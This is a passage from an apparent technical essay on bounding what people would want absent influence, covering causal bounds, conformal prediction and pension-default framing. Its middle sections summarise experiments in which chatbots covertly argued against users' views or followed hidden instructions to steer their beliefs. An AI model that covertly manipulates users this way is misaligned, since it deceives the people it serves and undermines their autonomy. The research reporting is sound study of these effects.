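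| Assumption | Range for *q* | Effect on the exposed, in points | Share of all 1,000 who would want the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | −30 to 70 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Monotone response | 0 to 0.70 | 0 to 70 | 0.24 to 0.52 |
| Monotone selection | 0.40 to 1 | −30 to 30 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| Both monotone assumptions | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0 to 30 | 0.40 to 0.52 |
| Γ = 2 | 0.20 to 0.70 | 0 to 50 | 0.32 to 0.52 |
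| Γ = 1.5 | 0.27 to 0.60 | 10 to 43 | 0.35 to 0.48 |
| Γ = 1.5 and monotone selection | 0.40 to 0.60 | 10 to 30 | 0.40 to 0.48 |

### Capping the size of the effect

An analyst can also assume a limit on how much the influence changed a person's rating. Suppose she now rates how much she wants something at 80 on a 100-point scale. If the influence moved her rating by at most 15 points, she would have given a rating between 65 and 95 without it. If the analyst also assumes that the influence could only have raised her rating, the range narrows to between 65 and 80. This method doesn't need unexposed people either, but the analyst needs a reason to choose 15.

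Randomised experiments could supply a baseline, and researchers have run several large ones on persuasion by conversational AI since 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated political statements from 0 to 100, then talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

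The average effect was 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training method and personalisation would have an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement. A cap of 15 points on the average effect would therefore hold for a typical conversation in these experiments, but it would be slightly too low for the most persuasive combination and much too low for that combination's effect on people who initially disagreed.

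The average effect differs between settings. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The average AI effect in their first two studies was 13.9 points. The debaters had chosen the issues they expected to argue most persuasively, which may partly explain the higher figure. Of the participants who initially opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. Effects on support for election candidates are smaller. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments in several countries, reports shifts of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale.

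How the influence reaches people can matter even more. Velez and colleagues randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. For eight weeks, some used the chatbot that covertly argued against their view on basic income, while the others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the ordinary users had one openly persuasive conversation about it. The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points.

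Much of the difference arose because the covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. But Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people whom the chatbot tried to persuade. They suggest that a brief mention in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

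These two results would give very different caps for the product campaign. If the campaign moved nobody backwards and its effect was at most 21 points, *q* is between 0.49 and 0.70. If its effect was at most 1 point, *q* is between 0.69 and 0.70. To choose between these caps, an analyst would have to argue that the campaign resembled one kind of persuasion more than the other. The analyst can't settle that from the survey, and a product advertisement may not resemble either.

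### Why an average does not cap one person's lasting change

Even a well-chosen cap on the average effect doesn't limit how far a particular person moved. An average of 9.4 points could mean that everyone moved by 9.4 points, or that one person in ten moved by 94 points and the rest didn't move. Under monotone response, which assumes that nobody moved backwards, at most 19% of people can have moved by 50 points or more, because a larger share would push the average above 9.4. The average still doesn't show who those people are.

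Individual ratings vary a great deal. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after they asked an AI system for everyday advice. In some conditions the system had hidden instructions to steer them. The median change was close to zero, but the standard deviation was about 22 points on a 100-point scale, and the average size of the change, ignoring direction, was about 16 points. These are simple before-and-after differences, and some of the variation comes from people giving slightly different ratings when asked twice, so the true spread of the effects is probably smaller. Still, a median near zero would be a poor basis for assuming that the system barely moved anyone.

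The experiments mostly measured attitudes right after a conversation. A counterfactual value concerns what the person would want now, perhaps years after the influence began, and many effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in their later experiments after five to ten months, the average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A low cap on the average effect would therefore be reasonable for a single conversation ten months ago.

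Not every effect fades, however. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 participants in which a conversation's effect on intellectual humility was virtually the same two weeks later. A cap that assumed rapid fading would have been wrong over those two weeks, although that is a short time.

Many influences also continue for years. If one conversation moves people by 9 points, a hundred might move them much further, or the later ones might add almost nothing. Velez and colleagues found no larger effect among people whose earlier conversations offered more openings for persuasion, even though those people went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the people with the fewest openings. This is some evidence against a steady build-up, but we can't infer much from it about a system that tries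 to persuade someone every day, because even the group with the most openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks.

A cap on how far influence can shift attitudes may not hold for behaviour, which is often all that a value learner can observe. In the experiments behind *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. Across the models, types of conversation and persuasion strategies tested, the versions that most increased support for a petition did not reliably produce the most signatures. An analyst who infers what people want from what they do would therefore need to base the cap on experiments that measured behaviour.

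## How much can be said about one person rather than a group?

Suppose an analyst learned that *q* is exactly 0.40, so 160 of the 400 exposed people would have wanted the product without the campaign. Since 280 of the 400 want it now, the campaign raised the group's total by 120. But someone acting on behalf of one of these people needs to know whether that person is among the 160. Even the exact value of *q* isn't enough to tell, because nobody observes Y0 and Y1 for the same person.

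### Two stories with the same totals

The campaign may have won over 120 people and put nobody off. In that case, the 160 who would have wanted the product without the campaign still want it, and they are 57% of the 280 who want it now. Or the campaign may have won over all 240 people who would not have wanted the product and put off 120 of the 160 who would have. Again 280 people want it, but only 40 of them, or 14%, would have wanted it anyway.

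The true overlap is at most 160, because only 160 people would have wanted the product without the campaign. It is at least 40, because 280 and 160 add up to 440, 40 more than the 400 exposed people. For an exposed person who wants the product now, the probability of wanting it without the campaign is between 0.14 and 0.57. For one of the 120 who don't want it now, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, since none of them would have wanted it in the first story and all of them would have in the second.

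In general, for an exposed person who wants the product now,

max(0, *q* + 0.70 − 1) / 0.70 ≤ P(Y0 = 1) ≤ min(*q*, 0.70) / 0.70.

These are *Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds*, which limit how often two things can occur together when we know only how often each occurs. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Jun and Lee, 2025) applies them to the persuasion rate. With *q* at 0.40, 240 people would not have wanted the product without the campaign. The campaign persuaded 120 of them in the first story and all 240 in the second, so the persuasion rate is between 50% and 100%.

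Monotone response, the assumption that the influence moved nobody against its own direction, rules out the second story. If it holds, the 120 people who do not want the product now would not have wanted it without the campaign either. All 160 who would have wanted it are therefore among the 280 who want it now, so the probability that someone who wants it now would have wanted it without the campaign is 160/280, or about 0.57. If the campaign put off at most 20 people, that probability is between 0.50 and 0.57, and for someone who does not want the product now it is at most 0.17.

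The table gives the probability that an exposed person who wants the product now would have wanted it without the campaign.

| What the analyst knows about *q* | Without monotone response | With monotone response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the survey | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| At least 0.40 (monotone selection) | 0.14 to 1 | 0.57 to 1 |
| 0.44 to 0.50 (two baselines, trends within 3 points) | 0.20 to 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.71 |
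| 0.47 (two baselines, equal trends) | 0.24 to 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 (imputation) | 0.14 to 0.57 | 0.57 |

Monotone response does not narrow the range in the first row because it restricts the overlap between the two groups of wanters, and the analyst also needs to know the second group's size. Without monotone response, even an exact *q* leaves a range more than 40 points wide.

### A probability for a group

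Even the single figure of 0.57 describes a group of 280 people, of whom 160 would have wanted the product and 120 would not. Each person's Y0 is either 0 or 1, and neither the survey nor a randomised experiment would show who has which value.

The probability also depends on which group the analyst places a person in. Suppose 200 of the exposed people had bought similar products before. Of these, 190 want the product now and 150 would have wanted it without the campaign. Among the other 200, 90 want it now and 10 would have wanted it without the campaign. The totals are still 280 and 160, but the same calculation within each group gives much narrower ranges, even without assuming monotone response. The probability of having wanted the product without the campaign is between 0.74 and 0.79 for a past buyer who wants it now, and between 0 and 0.11 for anyone else who wants it now.

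One analyst could therefore give a past buyer a range of 0.14 to 0.57 and another could give her 0.74 to 0.79, and both ranges would be correct for the groups they describe. The narrower range is more useful for deciding how to treat her, but calculating it requires *q* for past buyers separately, which in turn requires a baseline or assumptions for that group. The gain is also large only when the trait is a good predictor of what people want.

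### Did the campaign make her want it?

The same bounds answer a question about causes. In 1999 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three *probabilities of causation*. For the campaign, these are:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an exposed person who wants the product would not have wanted it without the campaign.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that an unexposed person who does not want the product would have wanted it after seeing the campaign.
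- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is the chance that a person would want the product if exposed and not otherwise.

The first is one minus the probability in the table, so with *q* at 0.40 and no monotone response it lies between 0.43 and 0.86. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived sharp bounds for all three. For the probability of necessity, the lower limit is

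(P(wants it now) − P(Y0 = 1)) / P(exposed and wants it now) = (0.52 − 0.40) / 0.28 = 0.43,

and the upper limit is

(P(Y0 = 0) − P(unexposed and does not want it)) / P(exposed and wants it now) = (0.60 − 0.36) / 0.28 = 0.86.

If a formula gives a figure below 0, the limit is 0, and if it gives a figure above 1, the limit is 1. All the probabilities are shares of the full 1,000 people. The survey supplies every term except the share who would want the product without the campaign. An experiment that withheld the campaign from a random sample could supply that share. Tian and Pearl show that with only the survey or only the experiment, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 1.

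Courts face this question when someone blames an illness on a chemical. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a *relative risk* above 2, meaning that the illness is more than twice as common among exposed people. If exposed and unexposed people were otherwise alike, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/(relative risk), so a relative risk above 2 makes it more likely than not that the exposure was necessary. A lower relative risk doesn't rule this out. The campaign's relative risk is 0.70/0.40, or 1.75, which fails the test, but the probability of necessity could still be as high as 0.86.

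The legal test also depends on the two groups being alike. If the exposed group was keener to begin with and *q* is 0.47, the probability of necessity under monotone response is 0.33. The relative risk alone would give a lower limit of 0.43, which is too high.

Bounds on a group can still be informative about its members when the bounds are close to 0 or 1. In the study of television debates, Jun and Lee estimate that, among people whose voting intentions matched their votes after a debate, at most 0.84% would not have had that match without it. Allowing for sampling error raises the limit to 1.98%. If the two monotone assumptions hold, one can say of any such voter that the debate did not create the match, and be right at least 98% of the time.

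### Computing bounds for more complicated cases

Each person is one of four types: they would want the product with or without the campaign, want it in neither case, be won over by the campaign, or be put off by it. People of each type can be exposed or unexposed, which makes eight groups of unknown size. The survey and *q* fix the sums of some of these sizes. For example, the exposed people who would want the product either way and those whom the campaign won over must total 280. A computer can search all the group sizes that satisfy these sums for the smallest and largest possible values of the probability in question. This is a *linear programme*, and Tian and Pearl used one to obtain their bounds. The bounds are sharp because the search covers every possibility.

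Real cases have more variables. A recommender system may change what people watch, which changes what they want, while unrecorded traits affect both. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, extend the method to any *causal diagram*, a drawing whose arrows show which variables may affect which others. This is hard mainly because an unrecorded trait could take infinitely many values and affect the recorded variables in any way. They prove that if the recorded variables have finitely many values, the analyst can replace each unrecorded cause with one that has a limited number of values and still represent every counterfactual possibility.

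The number of values comes from counting the ways people can respond. In the campaign, a person is either exposed or not, and can respond to exposure in four ways, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 values. Suppose the advertiser emailed a random half of the 1,000 people an invitation to view the campaign. Each person could respond to the invitation in four ways: view the campaign whether or not they are invited, never view it, view it only if invited, or view it only if not invited. That gives 4 × 4 = 16 values.

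The analyst then searches for the smallest and largest values of the counterfactual probability among all models that fit the diagram and the data. When a diagram has several independent unrecorded causes, their probabilities multiply, and the search becomes a *polynomial programme*. An exact solution may take exponential time in the worst case, so Zhang and colleagues also developed methods to approximate the bounds by random sampling.

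The resulting bounds are only as believable as the diagram, since every missing arrow is an assumption that one thing does not affect another. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that the Tian-Pearl bounds can also be tightened when an analyst is sure of only some of the arrows. Another extension, *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022), covers influences and outcomes with more than two values.

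### An interval for one person's rating

When a value is a rating on a scale, an analyst can aim for an interval that probably contains one person's Y0. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered, turns the output of any predictive model into intervals with a guaranteed success rate. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, adapted it to counterfactuals. Suppose a woman saw the campaign and now rates how much she wants the product at 80 out of 100. A 90% interval for the rating she would have given without the campaign takes six steps:

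1. Divide the unexposed people, whose Y0 is on record, at random into a training group and a calibration group.
2. Train a model on the training group to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of ratings among people with given recorded traits.
3. For each person in the calibration group, measure how far the actual rating falls outside the predicted limits. A rating inside the limits gets a negative score.
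4. Weight each calibration person by the odds of exposure for someone with their traits, so that people who resemble the exposed group count for more.
5. Find the margin that is at least as large as the scores of people who carry 90% of the total weight. The total includes the woman's own weight, and the calculation treats her unknown score as infinitely large.
6. Widen the limits that the model predicts for her by this margin on both sides.

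If the model predicts limits of 30 and 60 for her and the margin is 5, her interval is 25 to 65. Her rating is now 80, so the interval for the campaign's effect on her is 15 to 55 points.

To see why this works, suppose there are 99 calibration people with equal weights. The margin is then the 90th smallest of their scores. If the woman's Y0 arises in the same way as theirs, her score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin. The interval therefore succeeds 90% of the time even if the model is bad, though a bad model makes the margin larger and the interval wider.

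The guarantee holds in a randomised trial. Without randomisation, Lei and Candès have to make the same missing-at-random assumption as imputation with matching, and they need a good estimate of either the odds of exposure or the percentiles. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) concludes that the assumption is often hard to justify in observational studies.

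### Coverage is an average over people

A success rate of 90% means that the intervals contain the true value for 90% of people, not that each person's interval has a 90% chance of containing it. The method could succeed for 95% of a group of 900 people and 45% of a group of 100, and the overall rate would still be 90%. Someone with unusual tastes might belong to the smaller group without anyone knowing.

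Lei and Candès point out that, without further assumptions, no method with usefully narrow intervals can guarantee the stated rate for every combination of traits. In practice the rate may still be fairly even. In their simulations, some people's outcomes were much less predictable than others', and two of the three versions of their method stayed close to the intended rate even for the least predictable people. The three existing methods they compared had lower success rates for those people, although two of them were designed for averages rather than individuals.

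### Allowing for unrecorded traits

Jin and colleagues drop the assumption that recorded traits capture every relevant difference between the groups, and assume instead that unrecorded traits changed the odds of exposure by at most a factor of Γ. A calibration person's correct weight could therefore be up to Γ times larger or smaller than the one in step 4. The method uses the least favourable combination of weights, giving low weights to people with small scores and high weights to people with large ones. With 99 calibration people who would otherwise have equal weights, setting Γ to 2 moves the margin from the 90th smallest score to the 98th.

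As Γ grows, the interval widens until it includes the possibility that the influence had no effect on the person. Jin and colleagues call the Γ at which this happens the person's *Γ-value*, which is a breakdown value for one individual.

They calculated Γ-values for students who had taken part in a mindset programme, to test whether it had improved each student's academic performance. The dataset came from a data challenge whose results appeared in 2019. At the 90% level, 20% of the students had Γ-values above 1.05, 7.2% had values above 2, and a few reached 5. For most students, the method gave no convincing evidence of a benefit even if unrecorded traits hardly mattered, though this doesn't show that the programme failed to help them.

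The result for the 7.2% is also weaker than it may appear. If Γ is truly no more than 2, the method is guaranteed to wrongly credit the programme with a benefit for at most 10% of all students. That allows 100 errors among 1,000 students, but only 72 of them would have Γ-values above 2, so all 72 findings could be wrong under the guarantee alone. This is unlikely, because a student gets such a value only if their result lies above the whole range predicted without the programme. In simulations where the effect varied between people, everyone the method singled out had benefited. Jin and colleagues leave a guarantee for selected groups to a companion paper.

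Experimental data can replace the assumed Γ. In *Conformal Counterfactual Inference under Hidden Confounding*, Chen, Ton and colleagues (2024) combine a large set of ordinary records with a small randomised experiment. They train a classifier that uses people's traits and outcomes to distinguish the two kinds of record, then use its estimated probabilities to weight the ordinary records. Their tests included recommender data. A platform that shows some users random recommendations could use the method, but an analyst with only the campaign survey would lack the experimental data it needs.

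### What her present rating adds

Lei and Candès, like Jin and colleagues, calculate the interval for the woman's Y0 from her recorded traits alone. They use her present rating of 80 only when they subtract to find the effect. Someone with the same traits who now gives a rating of 50 would get the same interval of 25 to 65.

This ignores evidence that most people would consider relevant. Someone who is unusually keen after a campaign was probably keener than average before it. How much her present rating tells us about the rating she would have given without the campaign depends on ρ, the correlation between the two potential ratings among people with the same traits. Bodik, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects*, call any assumption about ρ a *cross-world assumption*, because it links two histories, only one of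 which occurs. Data on the two groups cannot determine ρ, for the same reason that the survey cannot determine where the overlap falls between 40 and 160 people.

Suppose people with the woman's traits would give an average rating of 65 with the campaign and 45 without it, and that the two ratings are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 12. Her rating of 80 is 15 points above the average with the campaign. The 90% interval for her Y0 depends on ρ as follows.

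| Assumed ρ | Interval for her rating without the campaign |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 to 65 |
| 0.5 | 35 to 70 |
| 0.8 | 45 to 69 |
| 1 | exactly 60 |

An analyst who allows any ρ from −1 to 1 has to report an interval of about 20 to 70, which is wider than the interval of 25 to 65 based on traits alone. The narrower interval is correct on average over people with her traits, but it can be badly wrong for those with extreme ratings. If ρ is 0.8, people with the same traits who now give a rating of 90 would have given 65 on average without the campaign. Since 65 is the top of the narrower interval, that interval would miss the true value for about half of them. A value learner that used it to correct the wants of people with the highest ratings would be relying on it where it is least reliable.

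Bodik and colleagues use assumptions about ρ to calculate intervals for the effect on new people, for whom neither rating is on record. These intervals were often less than a third as wide as those from other methods. To choose ρ, they suggest asking how much of the unexplained variation comes from stable traits that matter in both histories. If such traits account for 60% of it in each history, and the rest is unrelated, ρ is 0.6. Extra information about some of the people, such as a detailed questionnaire, can also set a lower limit on ρ. If the questionnaire predicts both ratings well, the analyst can calculate how much correlation it accounts for. ρ is at least that high, provided that whatever the questionnaire misses does not push the two ratings in opposite directions.

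Their example of a high ρ is a drug for high blood pressure, since genes, stiff arteries and long-term habits raise a patient's pressure with or without it. Stable tastes could similarly justify a high ρ for a product campaign. A high ρ is harder to defend for an influence that leaves everyone wanting the same thing, such as an addictive drug, because people's present wants would then reveal little about how they would have differed from one another without it.

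## What happened when economists bounded preferences behind influenced choices?

In the campaign example, the wants of unexposed people count as uninfluenced, but many choices have no such reference point. Whether an employee joins a pension plan can depend on what happens if she does nothing, and either joining or not joining has to be the default. Economists call a feature like this, which changes what people choose but not what is good for them, a *frame*. Several economists have asked how much an analyst can still infer about people's preferences when a frame affects their choices, and the answer is often a range.

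### Ranking only what people never reverse

Economists usually infer preferences from choices. If someone picks tea when she could have had coffee, they conclude that she prefers tea. That inference fails if she picks coffee whenever the menu lists it first. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a more cautious rule, which counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If she never chooses water when she could have tea or coffee, both rank above water. Tea and coffee stay unranked, because she has chosen each of them when the other was available.

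The best options on a menu are those that nothing else on it outranks. Here they are tea and coffee, which together work like a range because they are the only options her choices don't rule out.

The rule can never rank options in a circle. Suppose it ranked tea above coffee, coffee above juice and juice above tea. If someone offered her all three, she could choose none of them, because each would be ranked below another drink on the menu. But she would choose something, so the circle is impossible. This argument works only if the analyst knows what she would choose from every menu, including the one with all three drinks.

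An analyst who follows the rule also never overrules a choice by treating it as a mistake. If a person chose coffee when tea was available, the analyst can't rank tea above coffee, so coffee remains among the best options. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs.

Some economists would rather infer what makes a person better off and treat choices only as evidence of it. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, objects that this needs assumptions nobody can check. Suppose a man splits a prize equally with a partner whenever the decision is his, because keeping it all would make him feel guilty. He might be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize, since he would have the money without the guilt, but his choices would never reveal this. Bernheim prefers to define welfare directly in terms of choice.

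The drawback of this caution is that it leaves many options unranked. Suppose seeing an arbitrary number can move a shopper's monthly spending on wine anywhere from $20 to $50. Every amount in that range is then a best option. The set of best options shrinks as the number's influence weakens, until one amount is left. It grows as the analyst takes more frames into account, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices might be nearly useless as a guide if the analyst counted every conceivable frame.

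They therefore let an analyst set aside choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left. Their behavior when they notice the traffic is a better guide to what they want. The analyst needs evidence of the misunderstanding, which might come from a test of what the person knew or from research on how the brain processes information.

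### One pension plan, two defaults

Applying the rule to an employee requires knowing what she would choose under each default, but company records usually show only one choice per person. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, found a way to learn about groups from such records.

Their data come from a large American health care and insurance firm that the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had studied earlier. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up if they wanted to join the pension plan. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically, with a contribution of 3% of salary, unless they declined. Enrolment was 49.1% when employees had to opt in and 85.9% when they had to opt out. Goldin and Reck wanted to know what share of employees actually preferred to be in the plan, and made four assumptions:

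- *Frame separability*: the default does not affect which option is better for an employee. This would fail if employees took the default as advice from the firm. Goldin and Reck point out that employees whom the firm had not enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the 3% rate, as they might have done if they saw it as advice.
- *Frame exogeneity*: the employees hired before and after the change would have responded in the same way to each default. The two groups had similar recorded characteristics.
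- *The consistency principle*: an employee who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses.
- *Frame monotonicity*: nobody would sign up under opt-in but decline under opt-out. This is monotone response, applied to a default. Enrolment was higher under opt-out in every group of employees that Goldin and Reck could distinguish, as the assumption predicts, although some individuals might still have gone the other way.

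Together, these assumptions mean that anyone who chose against the default revealed a preference. An employee who signed up when she had to opt in would, by monotonicity, also have stayed in the plan under opt-out. Her choice would have been the same under both defaults, so by the consistency principle she prefers to be in the plan. Similarly, an employee who declined automatic enrolment would not have signed up under opt-in, so he prefers to stay out. An employee who went along with the default may have preferred it or may simply have done nothing.

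Since the two groups of employees are alike, the analyst can combine their figures. Of all employees, 49.1% would enrol under either default and 14.1% under neither. The remaining 36.8% would follow the default. Among the 63.2% who choose consistently, the share who prefer the plan is 49.1/63.2, or 77.7%. Anyone who believes that the others have no preference of their own would stop at this figure. For the whole workforce, the share who prefer the plan is

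49.1% + 36.8% × (share of default-followers who prefer the plan).

As in Manski's formula for the homeless people Piliavin could not find, the data do not determine one term, so the share who prefer the plan is between 49.1% and 85.9%. The records also do not show which of the automatically enrolled employees were only following the default. Similarly, *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (2025) notes that, without data on individuals, it is very hard to identify the people whom a marketing tactic swayed.

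This unknown differs from a counterfactual value. The share of employees who would enrol without automatic enrolment is a single figure, 49.1%. The range arises because Goldin and Reck don't treat either default as neutral, and an employee who never got round to signing up may well have wanted the pension. The same distinction would apply to the campaign if a coin toss had decided who saw it. The share of exposed people who would have wanted the product without the campaign, *q*, would be 40%. But if unexposed people might overlook a product that suits them, the share it suits could be from 40% to 70%.

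### Adding assumptions one at a time

Goldin and Reck report how the answer changes as the assumptions get stronger. The table shows their figures as percentages. Each of the last three rows replaces the assumption in the third row with a stronger one.

| Assumptions | Consistent employees who prefer the plan | Other employees who prefer the plan | All employees who prefer the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
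| The first three only | 77.7 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 35.0 to 100 |
| All four | 77.7 | 0 to 100 | 49.1 to 85.9 |
| All four, and consistent employees are at least as keen as the others | 77.7 | 0 to 77.7 | 49.1 to 77.7 |
| All four, and both groups are equally keen | 77.7 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| All four, and both groups are equally keen at the same pay, age, sex and race | 77.7 | 70.9 | 75.0 |
| All four, and a model of when employees think about the choice | 77.7 | 56.1 | 69.2 |

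The first row allows for contrarians, who enrol only when enrolment is not the default. They would decline under opt-out, as 14.1% of workers did, so they make up at most 14.1% of the workforce. They would also be among the 49.1% who signed up under opt-in, so if they make up the full 14.1%, only 35.0% of workers would enrol under either default. The share who prefer the plan could then range from 35.0%, if everyone else prefers to stay out, to 100%, if everyone else prefers to be in.

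Contrarians can make choices a very misleading guide to preferences. Suppose 30% of people choose an option under one frame and 40% choose it under the other. Without monotonicity, as many as 70% might prefer the option, even though a majority rejected it under both frames.

For the third row, Goldin and Reck compared groups of employees. With other characteristics held constant, employees earning over $50,000 were 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also 41 points more likely to prefer the plan. Groups that chose more consistently tended to like the plan more, which suggests that default-followers are less likely to prefer it than consistent employees are. If so, at most 77.7% of default-followers prefer the plan, and the upper limit for the whole workforce falls to 77.7%.

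Like monotone selection, this assumption only specifies which of two groups is keener. The order could be reversed among employees with the same pay and background, but Goldin and Reck see little reason to expect that, and the assumption seems fair for this firm. Applying it elsewhere would require new evidence, because people with a strong interest in an option may be the most likely to ignore a default in one setting and the least likely in another.

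The model in the last row assumes that considering anything other than the default takes mental effort, and that an employee makes the effort only if enough is at stake for her. Under these assumptions, employees who follow the default value the two options about equally, so they are more evenly divided than the rest, and only 56.1% of them prefer the plan.

The three single figures span 8.5 points, but the range in the third row is 28.6 points wide and extends down to 49.1%. Much of the single figures' apparent agreement on an answer in or near the seventies therefore comes from the assumptions. All the rows with monotonicity support the conclusion that about half of employees or more prefer the plan.

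Other economists have tried to narrow such ranges with models of how people choose. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) describes one form of limited attention under which ordinary choice data are enough to identify welfare. But *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) points out that for several well-known models of imperfect choice, more than one version can fit the data even if the analyst sees a choice from every possible menu. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) reports that under weaker assumptions, the range for the distribution of people's preferences is commonly large.

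*Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) considers workers whose AI agents decide how much they work and earn. The analyst keeps every account of a worker's welfare that fits evidence such as stated preferences, audits and the worker's overrides of the agent. These accounts give a range for how much the worker would gain or lose by earning more. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, it shows whether the worker would be better off earning more or earning less, even if it is too wide to show the size of the gain.

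### Making the frame weaker

An analyst can also narrow the range by finding or creating conditions that make people less susceptible to the frame without changing what they prefer. Goldin and Reck call such a change in conditions a *decision quality instrument*. A simpler form, more time to decide, or a warning about the default might work.

They illustrate it with invented figures for an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. At first, 40% of customers allow this when they have to opt in and 65% when they have to opt out, so between 40% and 65% prefer to allow it. When the company makes it easier to choose, the figures become 45% and 50%. Preferences have not changed, so the range narrows to 45–50%.

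The same figures show how extrapolating from consistent people can go wrong. Before the change, 40% of customers allowed the use of their data under either default and 35% under neither, so 75% chose consistently. Of these, 53% preferred to allow it. Anyone who assumed that the other customers had the same preferences would have estimated that 53% of all customers preferred to allow it, which is outside the later range. The change made another 20% of customers consistent, and only a quarter of these preferred to allow it.

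For an influence such as the campaign, an analyst could warn a random half of the audience that the advertiser is trying to persuade them. If the warning only weakened the campaign's influence, the gap between exposed and unexposed people would shrink. But the warning might also put people off the product, and then the analyst could not use the smaller gap in this way.

### When everyone has the same default

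If the firm had always enrolled its employees automatically, its records would show only that 85.9% were in the plan. Under the same four assumptions, the 14.1% who declined must have preferred to stay out. The other 85.9% could be any mixture of people who wanted the pension and people who stayed in only because it was the default, so the share who prefer the plan could be anywhere from 0% to 85.9%.

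This range follows from Goldin and Reck's proof when one of the two enrolment figures is missing. The opt-in data had raised the lower limit from 0% to 49.1%. An influence that reaches everyone also leaves the lower limit at 0, because there are no unexposed people to supply the missing figure. For the campaign, monotone response alone put *q* between 0 and 0.70, and the lower limit rose only when the analyst added data on unexposed people.

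Even the range of 0% to 85.9% requires the analyst to know that the default influences people and in which direction. Goldin and Reck generally take choices at face value unless a framing effect appears in the data, and none can appear when everyone has the same default. An analyst who did not suspect the default would report that 85.9% of employees prefer the plan, which is the top of the range that the two defaults imply.

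### How much a cautious rule leaves undecided

Critics of Bernheim and Rangel's rule expected it to leave too many options unranked to be of much practical use. Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tested this on two existing datasets. They counted how many options on each menu remained best under the rule. A count of one is the most precise answer possible.

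The first set came from an experiment in which 102 students chose between payment plans. Every plan paid €48 in total over nine months, but some paid more at the start and others more at the end. There were four plans with two instalments and four with three. Each student chose from every possible menu within each group of four, which made 22 choices. The choices of 53% of the students were inconsistent. For these students, an average of 1.32 of the roughly 2.5 plans per menu remained best.

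The second set recorded ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. Bouacida and Martin treated each month's groceries as one choice. The menu was every monthly basket the person ever bought that they could have afforded at that month's prices and spending. Everyone's choices were inconsistent at some point, yet an average of only 1.31 baskets per menu remained best. A more cautious rule, the economist Hiroki Nishimura's *transitive core*, left an average of 1.38 plans per menu in the first set and 1.60 baskets in the second.

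In an earlier version of the study, with 1,190 households, Bouacida and Martin wrote that they had not expected such precise results. In that version, Bernheim and Rangel's rule could rank 80% of the pairs of plans among students with inconsistent choices and 99% of the pairs of baskets among households.

The students' result is more informative because each pair of plans appeared together on four menus, which gave a student several chances to contradict an earlier choice. A household bought each basket only once. On average, about 64 of a household's 7,140 pairs of baskets stayed unranked. In about half of these pairs, the household could have afforded each basket when it bought the other. In the rest, neither basket was affordable when the household bought the other, so its purchases gave no basis for ranking them. The household data also lacked choices from many possible menus, so the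 guarantee against circles did not hold, and the rule ranked some baskets in a circle for 21% of households.

Neither dataset contained a deliberate attempt to change what people wanted. Bouacida and Martin reasonably expect that the order of a list or a special display in a shop swayed some of the choices, but they did not compare choices with and without such influences. Their test therefore shows that ordinary inconsistency leaves few options undecided, but not that the remaining option is what a person would have chosen without an influence that was present throughout.

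### Consistent choices under a permanent influence

Suppose the 400 people exposed to the campaign all use an online shop that lists the product first for a random half of them and last for the other half. 72% choose the product when it comes first and 68% when it comes last, which averages to the 70% in the survey. If list position is the frame, then under Goldin and Reck's four assumptions, the share who prefer the product is between 68% and 72%.

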